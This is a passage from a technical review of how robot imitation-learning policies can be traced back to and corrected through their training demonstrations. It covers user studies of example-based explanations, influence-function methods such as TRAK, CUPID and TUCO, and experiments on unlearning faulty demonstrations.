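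On the training track, both groups' cars averaged about 50 tiles of track per second. The group with instructions needed about 5,500 demonstration examples to reach that speed, while the other group needed 9,700. At the simulator's 25 steps per second, those are probably about three and a half and six and a half minutes of driving. On new tracks, the cars taught with instructions were about 8 tiles per second faster. Their advantage on the training track grew when they started in an awkward position or when noise disturbed the controls.

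The comparison doesn't show how much the summary contributed, because the same group also had the instructions and a different kind of policy. Some participants borrowed terms from the summary to write more precise instructions. The two groups rated their cars similarly on how well they would drive on new tracks, so the people whose cars generalised better didn't foresee that advantage. Zhu and colleagues also let users remove a demonstration or instruction, but the summary doesn't show which one caused a fault.

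### Showing people the responsible example

No published robot study appears to have tested whether seeing the training example behind a mistake helps people correct it. Tyshka and Louie's reviewer improved a robot by editing its stored examples, but the study had no comparison group that worked without seeing the examples. The studies of prototype policies didn't ask people to change any training data.

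The closest experiments used simulated agents. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) divided an agent's training trajectories into clusters and retrained the agent without each cluster in turn. They attributed the agent's choice in a given situation to the cluster whose removal changed that choice the most, then showed the three trajectories from that cluster that best matched the situation. The retraining shows that the choice depended on the cluster as a whole, but the three examples were selected for their similarity to the situation, so removing only those three might not change the choice.

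Deshmukh and colleagues asked people to attribute behaviour to trajectories themselves on a simple grid. The participants were wrong 30% of the time on average and missed important trajectories. This supports using a program to find the examples, but it doesn't show that people can do anything useful with them.

Two replications make it less clear how well people understand these explanations. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) could not support one of the original paper's main claims, that people correctly identify the trajectories behind an agent's decision, because the original experiments were too limited. In *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) found that the method worked but that people had more trouble interpreting its explanations in more complex environments.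 This replication covered a grid, a video game and a simulated running robot, all simpler to watch than a real kitchen.

In the original study, people tried to match trajectories to a decision, but they weren't asked to repair a robot. A direct test could start with a known fault, as Merker and colleagues did. Experimenters could plant a bad recording, leave a gap in the data or use a poor encoder. One group would see only the robot's failed attempt, a second would also see the recordings it was traced to, and a third would see unrelated recordings of the same task. The third group matters because any recording might help by reminding people what a good performance looks like. Experimenters would then check whether people chose the right repair and whether the robot improved.

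### Trusting a plausible neighbour

If the robot retrieves a recording that looks like the present scene, its owner may assume the movement is right. Studies of people using AI advice give some idea of how serious this danger is, though their findings differ.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), 26 people thought aloud while making decisions with AI advice in two tasks, one using tables of data and the other using text. Some explanations highlighted the features that had affected the AI's prediction. Others showed two similar training examples, each with the AI's prediction and the correct answer. The examples were more effective than the highlighting. They made people less likely to follow bad advice, and people using them did better than either people or the AI alone.

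A likely reason is that such examples can reveal the AI's mistakes. If it was wrong about both similar cases, people have good reason to doubt it now. A list of a robot's nearest neighbours lacks this information because it shows only what the demonstrator did, which usually looks sensible. The information would be easy to add in a nearest-neighbour policy. The program could temporarily remove the retrieved recording, compute what the robot would have done in the recorded situation, and show both movements side by side. If the demonstrator moved the cup right and the robot would have moved it left, the owner knows that the robot is unreliable in scenes like this one.

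A randomised experiment, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), found no evidence that examples, highlighted features or both improved people's reliance on AI advice, compared with the advice alone. It describes example-based explanations as showing similar inputs with the model's outputs, so its result may differ from the earlier study's because people couldn't see where the model had been wrong. Thinking aloud may also have made the 26 people in the earlier study more careful. Examples therefore can't be counted on to prevent over-trust, but neither study found that they made it worse. In Vamshi and Yang's driving study, people who saw prototypes were better at recognising scenes where the car would fail.

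*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) reports interviews with machine-learning practitioners from high-risk fields, who were positive overall about using training examples as explanations, although end-users and developers had different priorities. Their approval is weak evidence that the examples lead to better decisions. In the grid study, the runs improved people's teaching but didn't make them feel they understood the robot better, so people's opinions are a poor substitute for measuring the result.

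These studies can help determine whether a person should trust the robot's next action, but they don't help much in deciding what to edit, because participants only had to make a decision with the AI's advice and never had to repair the AI.

### Judging the example and choosing the repair

Even a careful owner may be unable to tell whether a single frame is good. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but the grid study provides some indirect evidence. After watching the runs, people predicted the robot's final goal correctly 96% of the time and its next move 80% of the time, and they became no more certain about the moves. Gu and colleagues suggest that several moves may be equally good at a given moment. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the goal question had only three possible answers. But a robot's owner has the same difficulty with a frame like C, which could be a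 slip or a detour. A short clip that includes the end of the recording would at least show which of the two it was.

People may see an example clearly and still not know why it mattered. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) discusses a program that wrongly classifies a lion as a non-carnivore and offers a training picture of a tiger as the explanation. The picture doesn't show which feature of the tiger mattered or what would have changed the answer, so people can interpret it in more than one way. Similarly, if a robot explains its movement with a recording of a red cup, the owner may think the cup's position mattered when it was the colour. Also showing the most similar recording with a different action would give the owner something to compare.

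The objection best supported by robot studies is that people may repair the wrong thing. In the grid study, some people who got no feedback kept trying to "iron out a path" they had already taught when the robot needed demonstrations from elsewhere. Participants in Merker and colleagues' study saw the robot's faulty movement and still often worked on the wrong aim. Showing only the retrieved recording could make this worse by directing attention to data the robot already has. An owner who sees a good recording next to a bad outcome might delete the recording, which would widen the gap in the data that caused the failure.

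Raw distances and runs from untaught places would help the owner notice such a gap. An encoder fault is harder to find this way, because the distances are small and the robot may fail in places that the owner has taught thoroughly. The images can reveal the fault if the retrieved scenes are obviously different, as when a robot on its way to the coaster retrieves recordings of a red cup going to the sink. Tyshka and Louie found their robot's tracking problem by looking at retrieved examples, but they had built the system. No user study has measured whether an owner without that knowledge would recognise the same problem or would start deleting good recordings.

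## How is a neural network policy's behaviour attributed to demonstrations?

To trace a neural network's behaviour to a demonstration, an engineer has to work out what the network would have done if it had been trained without that demonstration, because the network doesn't choose actions by looking up similar demonstrations.

### Retraining on part of the data

The direct method is leave-one-out retraining. The engineer removes one demonstration, retrains the network from scratch, runs the new policy on the robot and compares it with the old one, then repeats this for every demonstration. Agia and colleagues needed about 15 hours on two graphics cards to train the vision-language-action model π0 on a single task. One of their tasks had 120 demonstrations, so leaving out each in turn would take about 1,800 hours, or 75 days, before any robot trials. Training is also partly random, so the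 engineer would have to repeat each retraining several times to tell whether the demonstration made the difference.

Leave-one-out retraining can also miss a mistake that occurs more than once, as in recordings 7 and 8 of the first cup example. If deleting either one alone changes nothing, both get a score of zero.

Training on random subsets of the demonstrations helps with this problem. Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, describe a technique called a datamodel, which other researchers had already used for image and language models. The engineer trains policies on many random subsets, measures how well each one performs, and fits a formula that predicts the performance from the examples in the subset:

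$$\hat f(\mathcal D')=\sum_{z\in\mathcal D'}v(z)$$

Here $\mathcal D'$ is the subset and $v(z)$ is the score of example $z$. Suppose the engineer trains on all four combinations of recordings 7 and 8, always keeping recording 9. The cup lands 0 cm from the coaster with neither faulty recording and 5 cm away with one or both. The best-fitting scores are 3.3 cm for each faulty recording, so this method identifies both. But because it adds the scores, it predicts an error of 3.3 cm with one faulty recording and 6.7 cm with two, instead of 5 cm in each case.

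In *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) scored short pieces of demonstrations. Their method, R2RISE, repeatedly hides random pieces, trains a policy on the rest, and adds the policy's game score to the total of every piece used to train it. Pieces that were often used to train high-scoring policies get high totals. They tested it on two Atari games, with 20 recordings of 1,000 frames each, made by a trained program instead of a person. They planned 100 retrainings for each combination of five random seeds and five proportions of hidden data, or 2,500 for each game and learning method.

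Zheng and colleagues checked the scores by training new policies on only the highest-scoring or only the lowest-scoring pieces. In BeamRider, the high-scoring pieces always produced the better policy. In Breakout, they did so until the policies were trained on more than 60% of the data, after which the results fluctuated. Scores computed with behaviour cloning were also useful for selecting data for a slower learning method, so a model that trains quickly can sometimes be used to score data for one that trains slowly. But Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of retrainings are impractical for a model that takes days to train.

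### The influence function

An influence function avoids this retraining. It uses the trained network to calculate how the parameters would shift if one example counted slightly more.

Training looks for parameters $\theta$ at which the average loss $\mathcal L$ is as small as possible, so its slope there is zero. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters move slightly, to a point $\theta_\epsilon$ where the slopes again cancel:

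$$\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, and setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives

$$C\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(z;\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-C^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

The matrix $C$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which describe how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If $f$ is the quantity of interest, the chain rule then gives

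$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

The last factor, $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$, is the gradient of the example's loss, and training on the example moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ reduces this effect in directions that the training data constrain tightly and leaves it large in the others. The first factor is the gradient of $f$, the quantity of interest, and describes how much $f$ changes when the parameters move. Each of the $n$ examples has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, and the estimated change in $f$ is $\frac1n\nabla f^{\top}C^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$.

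The formula can be checked by hand on the group of 40 frames from the section on clusters. The policy has one parameter, the sideways movement, and training sets it to the average of the frames' movements, 1.85 cm. If the loss is half the squared error, $C$ is 1, and the gradient for the frame with a movement of −4 cm is $1.85-(-4)=5.85$. The formula predicts that deleting this frame will increase the policy's movement by 5.85/40, or 0.146 cm. The true increase is 0.150 cm.

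The estimate is most accurate when each example is a small part of the data. For example, three frames with movements of +2, +2 and −4 cm have an average of 0. If the owner deletes the last frame, the formula predicts that the average will rise by 1.33 cm, but it actually rises by 2 cm.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Real networks often don't meet this condition, because many parameter settings can fit the data equally well. The Hessian is also too big to compute directly, since it has 100 trillion entries for a network with 10 million parameters.

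### TRAK's approximation

Agia and colleagues made the calculation manageable with TRAK, a method that Park, Georgiev and colleagues published in 2023. TRAK first shortens each gradient, a list with one number per parameter, by multiplying it by a random matrix. In these experiments, the shortened gradients had 4,000 numbers each. Random projections like this roughly preserve inner products, so gradients that pointed in similar directions still do afterwards.

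TRAK also replaces the Hessian with a matrix made from the gradients themselves, called a Gauss–Newton approximation. If $\tilde g_i$ is the shortened gradient of training example $i$ and $\tilde g'$ is the shortened gradient of the quantity of interest, the central part of the calculation is

$$\tilde g'^{\top}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde g_i\,\tilde g_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\tilde g_i$$

The matrix in the middle has 16 million entries instead of trillions, and a computer can invert it easily.

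TRAK can average the scores from several independently trained networks to reduce the effect of chance. Agia and colleagues used only one network to save computation, and say that using more would probably make the scores more accurate.

Diffusion policies need a further approximation because the calculation uses the probability that the policy chose a particular action, which is hard to compute when the policy removes noise in many steps. Substituting the training loss worked poorly, because the highest-scoring training examples rarely reflected the situations the robot had been in. Agia and colleagues instead used the squared size of the network's noise prediction, which studies of other diffusion models had found to match the effects of leaving examples out more closely. The final scores rely on several approximations of the leave-one-out difference, so only experiments can show whether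 they are useful.

### From single actions to success

To use an influence function, an engineer has to choose the quantity $f$, which in ordinary supervised learning is usually the prediction error on a test example. When a robot is in a new situation, nobody has recorded the right action, so the error can't be measured. A low error on recordings also doesn't guarantee that the robot will succeed, as the two encoders in the VINN door experiment showed.

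CUPID therefore uses the policy's expected return $J$, which is its average result when each success counts as +1 and each failure as −1. For a demonstration $\xi$, the influence function becomes

$$\Psi(\xi)=-\nabla J^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\xi)$$

where $\ell(\xi)$ is the policy's average loss over that demonstration. The difficulty is $\nabla J$, which seems to require a model of how cups swing and slide. But the probability of a whole attempt is a product of three kinds of terms: the probability of the starting situation, the policy's probability of each action, and the world's probability of each response. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. The physics therefore disappears when one differentiates:

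$$\nabla J=\mathbb E_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is an attempt by the robot and $R(\tau)$ is its result. This step comes from REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. Substituting it into the previous formula gives CUPID's main proposition:

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb E_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

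$H$ is the length of a demonstration, and $\Psi_a$ is the action influence from the first section (the effect of one recorded moment on the log-probability of one later action). The proposition holds if the policy minimises its training loss, the loss is twice differentiable, and its Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Agia and colleagues assume that all attempts and demonstrations have the same length only to simplify the notation.

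In practice, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train the policy, run it $m$ times and record whether each attempt succeeds.
2. Use TRAK to estimate the influence of every recorded moment in the demonstrations on every action in the attempts.
3. Combine these influences into one score per demonstration, counting those on failed attempts as negative and averaging over the attempts.
4. Remove the $k$ demonstrations with the lowest scores, or add the $k$ with the highest scores from a new batch, and retrain.

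Suppose the robot drops the cup in one attempt and succeeds in another. Recording 12, with the bad grasp, has a total influence of 6 on the failed attempt and 1 on the successful one, so its score is (−6+1)/2, or −2.5. Recording 31, with the good release, has a total influence of 4 on each attempt, so its score is zero.

Step 4 assumes that the scores add up. Suppose 30 of the 40 frames in the cup group move 2 cm to the right and 10 move 4 cm to the left. The average is 0.5 cm to the right. Adding the ten separate estimates predicts that deleting the leftward frames will increase it by 1.1 cm, but the true increase is 1.5 cm. Step 4 needs only the ranking, which is still right in this case. Interactions can be more complicated in a neural network, however. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring them may limit the benefit when the selected set is large.

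### CUPID's results

Agia and colleagues first tested CUPID on three simulated tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, with 300 human demonstrations per task. The benchmark labels each demonstration by quality. A rival method, DemInf, chose demonstrations with better labels than CUPID's, but the policies trained on CUPID's choices did as well or better. Even removing the demonstrations with the lowest quality labels made policies worse on two of the three tasks. Another rival method, which used the similarity between demonstrations and successful attempts instead of influence, consistently did worse than CUPID.

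The most striking simulated result was on Transport, a task for two robot arms, where a policy trained on less than 33% of the 300 demonstrations, with a tenth of the parameters, succeeded more often than the official diffusion policy trained on all of them. But those demonstrations were selected with a variant that combines CUPID's score with a quality measure that penalises demonstrations with unusually extreme influences. Deleting data also isn't always a good idea. About 15% of the demonstrations were enough for Lift, but on Square, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse.

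The next experiments used a real Franka arm, with 25 attempts to compute the scores and another 25 to test each policy. On a rope-tying task with demonstrations of mixed quality, CUPID improved the success rate by 38% on average.

In the next task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Eighty demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and forty showed it being lifted first. The experimenters then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After CUPID changed the mix of demonstrations, the new policies lifted the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. The quality measures did badly here because the sliding demonstrations were smoother and looked better.

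The proposition doesn't fully explain this success. If a policy always fails, a tiny change in its parameters will hardly ever make it succeed, so the exact influence of every demonstration on its expected return is close to zero. The estimated scores probably worked because they instead measured how strongly each demonstration supported the movements in the failed attempts. The sliding demonstrations supported those movements most and therefore got the lowest scores.

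A third task tested whether CUPID could find a spurious correlation, an accidental pattern in the data that the policy learns as a rule. The robot had to take a book off a shelf. It could pull the book out horizontally if the book was alone, but if another book lay on top, it had to pull vertically to avoid knocking the top book down.

| Recordings | Other book on top? | Background | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
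| 60 | No | White | Horizontal |
| 20 | Yes | White | Vertical |
| 40 | Yes | Dark | Vertical |

With a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and it succeeded in only 11 of 25 attempts (44%). CUPID gave low scores to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls with a white background, and removing some of them raised the success rate to 21 of 25 (84%). A rival method that learned to distinguish successful from failed scenes seems to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present in them but didn't cause them.

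All 60 horizontal recordings were correct. The policy went wrong because there were too many of them with that background, and looking at any single recording would not have shown this.

Agia and colleagues also used the selected demonstrations to post-train π0 (train the pretrained model further for a specific task). It did significantly better than when trained on all the demonstrations, so its pretraining hadn't taught it to ignore bad examples. But the scores used to select the demonstrations came from the smaller diffusion policies, so the experiment doesn't trace π0's own behaviour. *ATHENA* (2026) computes influence for π0 itself.

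Calculating CUPID's scores takes about as much computation as training the policy, far less than retraining it 120 times. However, someone still has to run the robot to collect attempts at the task. In simulation, the rankings stabilized after 25 to 50 attempts on the two easier tasks and 50 to 100 on Transport.

### Using held-out demonstrations instead of robot attempts

Other methods avoid running the robot by using a small set of good demonstrations that the policy hasn't trained on. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, compute a gradient for every moment in the training data and every moment in this validation set. They leave out the Hessian and scale every gradient to the same length. The score of a training moment is its greatest similarity to any validation moment:

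$$\text{score}(s,a)=\max_{(s',a')\in\mathcal V} g(s',a')^{\top}g(s,a)$$

where $\mathcal V$ is the validation set and $g$ is the scaled gradient. The method then averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps the highest-scoring demonstrations. When Lee and colleagues selected individual moments instead, they got too many nearly identical grasps and too few examples of reaching for the object.

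The method uses the maximum similarity because most validation moments are irrelevant to any one training moment. A recording of someone turning a screw, for example, has little bearing on picking up a cup. But the maximum can hide conflicts with other validation moments. If a training moment has similarities of 0.9, −0.5 and −0.6 with three validation moments, its score is 0.9, although the sum is −0.2. The method is therefore better suited to finding useful demonstrations than to showing an owner which one did harm.

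In one simulated test, the training set contained 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a drink can in the right bin, and the validation set contained ten successful attempts. Lee and colleagues report improvements of up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on a real robot over methods based on similar states and actions. For the real robot, which used the vision-language-action model GR00T N1, they computed gradients only for the layers that produce actions. The scores may therefore not reflect what the model learned from a demonstration about interpreting images.

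Dass and colleagues also used held-out demonstrations, but to select useful data for a new task from very large collections recorded for other tasks. For small policies they used the random subsets described above. For larger ones they differentiated through the training steps to calculate a metagradient, which measures how the result of training changes with the weight given to each example. Unlike the influence function, this method doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. Calculating the metagradient takes several times as much computation as training one policy on all the data.

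They checked whether error on held-out demonstrations was an acceptable substitute for running the robot. On a simulated pick-and-place task, they selected the top 10% of the data in three ways: retraining on subsets and measuring actual success, doing the same but measuring held-out error, and using metagradients. Measuring held-out error instead of actual success lowered the success rate only slightly, and using metagradients lowered it slightly further. The policies trained on the selected data still succeeded about seven times as often as one trained on all the data.

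This is consistent with Agia and colleagues' objection to prediction error. The data in DataMIL's test included other tasks and many poor attempts, and a rough measure is enough to reject those. In the recycling-bin task, sliding would have looked right most of the time on held-out demonstrations with the same mixture of sliding and lifting, and the problem appeared only when the robot ran with the altered bin.

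Dass and colleagues also applied DataMIL to Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of datasets from different laboratories and robots. The method selected data that helped a Tiago robot, although the collection contained no recordings of that robot. The researchers found that the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked examples often looked alike and came from the same robot or dataset, so a person comparing only the images would struggle to tell them apart. They suggest that similar situations can have very different recorded actions, some helpful and some harmful.

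### Tracing real attempts to simulated demonstrations

*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies CUPID's idea to robots that learn from many simulated demonstrations and a few real ones. It estimates how each simulated demonstration changes the probability of each recorded attempt by the real robot. CUPID immediately adds up such influences, whereas TUCO also keeps them as a list.

Suppose the robot has made three successful attempts. Demonstrations A and B each have influences of 4, 1 and 1 on them, and C has influences of 1, 4 and 1. Each demonstration's total is 6, so CUPID ranks them equally. TUCO would choose A and C, because B supports the same attempt as A. It divides each demonstration's list of influences into a part that contributes to the overall score and a remainder, and gives priority to demonstrations whose remainders differ from those of the demonstrations already selected.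 It also excludes demonstrations that contribute too little to success, however different they are.

In the real-robot experiments, each method chose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations for each of three tasks. The policies were then trained on these and ten successful attempts by the real robot, which had also provided the scores. The table shows the average success rate, with 40 trials per task.

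| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 real attempts only | 16.7% |
| 10 real attempts and all simulated demonstrations | 25.8% |
| Random half of the simulated demonstrations | 25.8% |
| Half chosen by DataMIL | 62.5% |
| Half chosen by CUPID | 73.3% |
| Half chosen by TUCO | 85.8% |

The choice of demonstrations clearly mattered more than their number. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because Zhu and colleagues had to adapt the competing methods. Their version of DataMIL, for instance, compared gradients in a single step instead of differentiating through training. When they moved demonstrations between two simulators, TUCO beat a version that ranked demonstrations as CUPID does by only 2.1 percentage points on average.

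All ten real attempts succeeded, so these scores measure how much a demonstration supports successful behaviour and can't trace a failure. If failed attempts were included, TUCO's lists could help a robot's owner by showing which demonstrations supported a particular failure, rather than giving only an average over all failures.

### What retraining has confirmed

| Method | What gets a score | What determines the score | Main cost |
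|---|---|---|---|
| R2RISE | Ten-frame pieces | Game results | Hundreds of retrainings |
| DataMIL | Groups of moments or whole demonstrations | Error on held-out demonstrations | Several times the cost of training |
| CUPID | Whole demonstrations | Success or failure of robot attempts | About the cost of training, plus the attempts |
| Quality over Quantity | Whole demonstrations | Closest match in a validation set | A gradient for every moment |
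| TUCO | Whole simulated demonstrations | Effects on attempts in the target setting | Gradients as in CUPID, plus choosing the set |

All five studies used their scores to select data and then retrained policies on it, with mostly good results. This is strong evidence that the highest-scoring demonstrations were useful as a group, but weaker evidence that any single score is accurate, since a method can select a good group even if it scores several of its members wrongly.

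An owner can use the scores to make a shortlist of suspect demonstrations and then test it. If CUPID gives six recordings much lower scores than the rest, the owner can remove all six, retrain the policy and run the robot again. That takes one retraining, or a few to allow for chance, instead of one for every demonstration. Removing the recordings together also catches mistakes that several of them share, as long as the shortlist includes every recording with the mistake.

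### Who sees the scores

In most of this work, a program ranks the demonstrations by score, keeps a fixed number and trains a new policy, without anyone looking at the scores first. People decide how many demonstrations to keep, and none of these methods determines that number reliably.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents CUPID as a way to interpret a policy and diagnose its failures, as well as to select data. Agia and colleagues also suggest that future work could examine what influential demonstrations have in common and use this to instruct people recording new ones. GUILD, the system from the first section that proposes what to record next, already does some of this. An engineer could also attribute behaviour to a person by adding up the scores of that person's demonstrations. For users who correct a robot after delivery, this also requires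 a log of the robot's updates.

Zheng and colleagues come closest to a visual explanation. The highest-scoring frames they found in Breakout mostly showed the ball bouncing off the blocks, walls and paddle. But they presented these as illustrations and didn't test whether the frames helped anyone understand or correct a policy.

Presenting the scores usefully would take some design work. If an attempt has 200 actions and there are 120 demonstrations of 200 moments each, CUPID estimates 4.8 million action influences for that attempt. Adding them up gives a short list of demonstrations, but the owner still has to understand why each one is on it. In the bookshelf task, the list would have been full of correct horizontal pulls. The owner would have needed to see them as a group, next to the 20 vertical pulls with the same white background, to notice what was wrong.

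## Does removing a demonstration remove what the robot learned from it?

Deleting a recording from a neural network's training data doesn't change the network already running on the robot. To remove what the network learned from the recording, someone has to retrain it without the recording or edit its parameters. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen data.

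A robot can stop making a mistake without having unlearned anything. In the first cup example, recordings 7 and 8 contained the same mistake, so a robot trained without recording 7 would still miss the coaster. If someone edits the robot to remove what it learned from recording 7 and it then puts the cup on the coaster, the edit changed more than that.

The right comparison is therefore with the policy the robot would have learned without the demonstration. Some methods have a different goal, such as *TrajDeleter* (2024), which is for agents that learn from recorded attempts and their rewards. It makes the agent perform worse in situations linked to the deleted trajectories. But an agent retrained without those trajectories might still perform well there if it learned the same behaviour from the remaining ones.

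Retraining is slow, so researchers look for cheaper edits that come close to the same result.

### Two retrained policies don't match each other

Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two policies trained on the same demonstrations will act slightly differently. The typical difference between two such policies is the noise floor, and no edited policy can be expected to match a retrained one more closely than that.

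In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, the study of the toppled cups, the team trained three policies on the 100 good demonstrations to measure how much retrained policies differ from each other. The policies used ACT, a neural network that plans 50 movements at a time, and the team compared their movements in the same recorded situations. Near where the 30 faulty demonstrations turn towards the wrong release point, the retrained policies differed from each other by 1.81 units on average. The policy trained on all 130 demonstrations differed from a retrained one by 3.99 units, and even a perfect edit would only reduce that difference to about 1.81.

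The floor also varies within the task. Near the end of the faulty demonstrations, the retrained policies differed by 7.27 units. A distance of 5 would be excellent there, but at the turning point it would be worse than making no edit.

### Editing a trained policy

The crudest edit is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the network worse at predicting the unwanted demonstrations. It doesn't teach the network a better action, and it can damage everything else the network has learned.

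Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Uncloning*, give the policy something to do instead. Their example is a robot that has learned to hand over a knife both handle first and blade first. Their method, MoRE, works as follows:

1. Train a small classifier to recognise which way of doing the task a recorded moment belongs to, using the policy's internal features or its predicted movements.
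2. Adjust the policy so that the classifier assigns the unwanted examples to an acceptable way.
3. At the same time, keep training the policy on the acceptable examples, so that it doesn't lose the skill.
4. Discard the classifier.

The second step applies only to moments that the classifier can't yet confidently assign to the unwanted way. Once the robot is holding out the blade, a small adjustment can no longer switch the robot to a different way, and trying tends to make its movements worse.

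Wang and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the robot completes the task in the desired way. On a simulated block-pushing task, MoRE raised success from 50% to 98.3%, compared with 100% for a policy retrained on the desired demonstrations. On a task where a four-legged robot had to choose a route, MoRE raised success from 50% to 84.3%, while retraining again reached 100%. Both parts of MoRE's training were necessary. On the route task, further training on the desired demonstrations alone left success at 49%, and redirection alone reduced it to 27%.

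MoRE can also work without the original demonstrations, using labelled attempts by the robot instead. This version reached 88% on the block-pushing task. But Wang and colleagues aim to change which behaviour the robot chooses, and they don't test whether the network retains traces of the unwanted demonstrations. They also caution that MoRE isn't a certified safety measure.

*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) edits vision-language-action models, in which an unwanted behaviour can depend on how the model sees an object, connects the image to the instruction, and chooses movements. The method trains small add-on modules in selected layers of the parts that handle each of these steps. This training makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted actions while preserving its performance on other examples, including some that closely resemble the unwanted ones.

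On OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, VLA-Forget and plain gradient ascent both scored 93 for forgetting, but the model succeeded in 78% of tasks after editing with VLA-Forget and 40% after gradient ascent. Storing the edited parameters at lower precision, a common way to make a model smaller, reduced the forgetting scores to 88 for VLA-Forget and 80 for gradient ascent. Some of the unwanted behaviour had apparently been suppressed rather than removed, and could come back.

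Ranjan and Polyzou say that their method does not guarantee erasure, and they leave open whether it removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses its expression. They compare it with other approximate methods instead of a model retrained without the removed data, so the results don't show how closely it matches what retraining would produce.

### The cup lands, but the network still shows traces

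The cup study tested both the policy's behaviour and whether traces of the faulty demonstrations remained. The team edited a policy trained on all 130 demonstrations, 100 good and 30 faulty, in three ways. One edit, "Redirect", is related to MoRE. At the moments where the faulty demonstrations begin to go wrong, it trained the policy towards actions from similar good demonstrations. The other two were gradient ascent on the faulty demonstrations and brief further training on the good ones.

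Each policy was tested with the cup in the same 20 starting positions, and people scored the videos without knowing which policy they were watching. The experiment was repeated with π0.5, a vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters. For π0.5, "retrained" means training a new add-on module on the good demonstrations while leaving the pretrained model fixed.

| Policy | ACT successes | π0.5 successes |
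|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the 30 | 20/20 | 19/20 |
| Redirect | 18/20 | 17/20 |
| Further training on the good 100 | 9/20 | 18/20 |
| Gradient ascent | 7/20 | 8/20 |
| Unedited | 5/20 | 2/20 |

Redirect looks successful when judged by the cups alone. The team then ran a membership test to check whether a model was trained on a particular demonstration. Networks usually predict the actions in their training data more accurately than those in similar data they weren't trained on, so the test compares the policy's average error on each of the 30 removed demonstrations with its error on ten similar ones that were never used for training.

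The result is the AUC, the probability that the policy predicts a randomly chosen removed demonstration better than a randomly chosen unused one. At an AUC of 1 the test separates the two groups perfectly, and at 0.5 it does no better than guessing.

The AUC was 1.000 for the unedited ACT policy and still 1.000 after redirect. It averaged 0.639 for policies retrained from scratch without the 30 demonstrations. The team's checks suggest that this average is above 0.5 because of chance differences between such small groups, so the fair comparison is 0.639 rather than 0.5.

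Redirect left traces because it changed only a small part of what the network had learned. The turn towards the wrong release point takes up 8.6% of the frames in the faulty demonstrations. In those frames, the edited policy's error rose to about the same level as a retrained policy's, but in the final part of the demonstrations it was still only a fifth as large. The membership test averages over the whole demonstration, so the repair hardly changes its result.

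The movements show a similar pattern. At the turning point, redirect reduced the distance to the retrained policy from 3.99 to 3.45, about a quarter of the way to the floor. This counts only the 25 movements that the robot carries out before planning again. Over all 50 planned movements, redirect closed three quarters of the gap. Near the end of the faulty demonstrations, the distance barely changed. The edit keeps the robot from turning towards the wrong place, but if it ends up there for another reason, it may well carry on as the faulty demonstrations did.

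### How gradient ascent can pass a membership test

Gradient ascent had almost the opposite effect. The table shows ACT after different numbers of editing steps. The last column is the policy's error on the 30 demonstrations divided by the error of retrained policies. A value below 1 means that the policy predicts the demonstrations better than the retrained policies do, so it may still retain some of what it learned from them.

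| Policy | Distance from retrained policy | AUC | Relative error on the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.81 | 0.639 | 1 |
| Unedited | 3.99 | 1.000 | 0.22 |
| Redirect, 200 steps | 3.45 | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| Ascent, 100 steps | 4.30 | 0.940 | 0.57 |
| Ascent, 200 steps | 5.25 | 0.650 | 0.84 |
| Ascent, 300 steps | 8.01 | 0.557 | 1.59 |
| Ascent, 400 steps | 7.97 | 0.533 | 1.83 |

After 200 steps the network's movements were less like a retrained policy's than before the edit, even though its AUC was almost the same as a retrained policy's. Someone who looked only at the AUC might have concluded that the network had forgotten the demonstrations. After 300 steps the network predicted the 30 demonstrations much worse than a policy that had never seen them. The AUC can't be used to detect this because it depends only on which errors are larger, not on how large they are.

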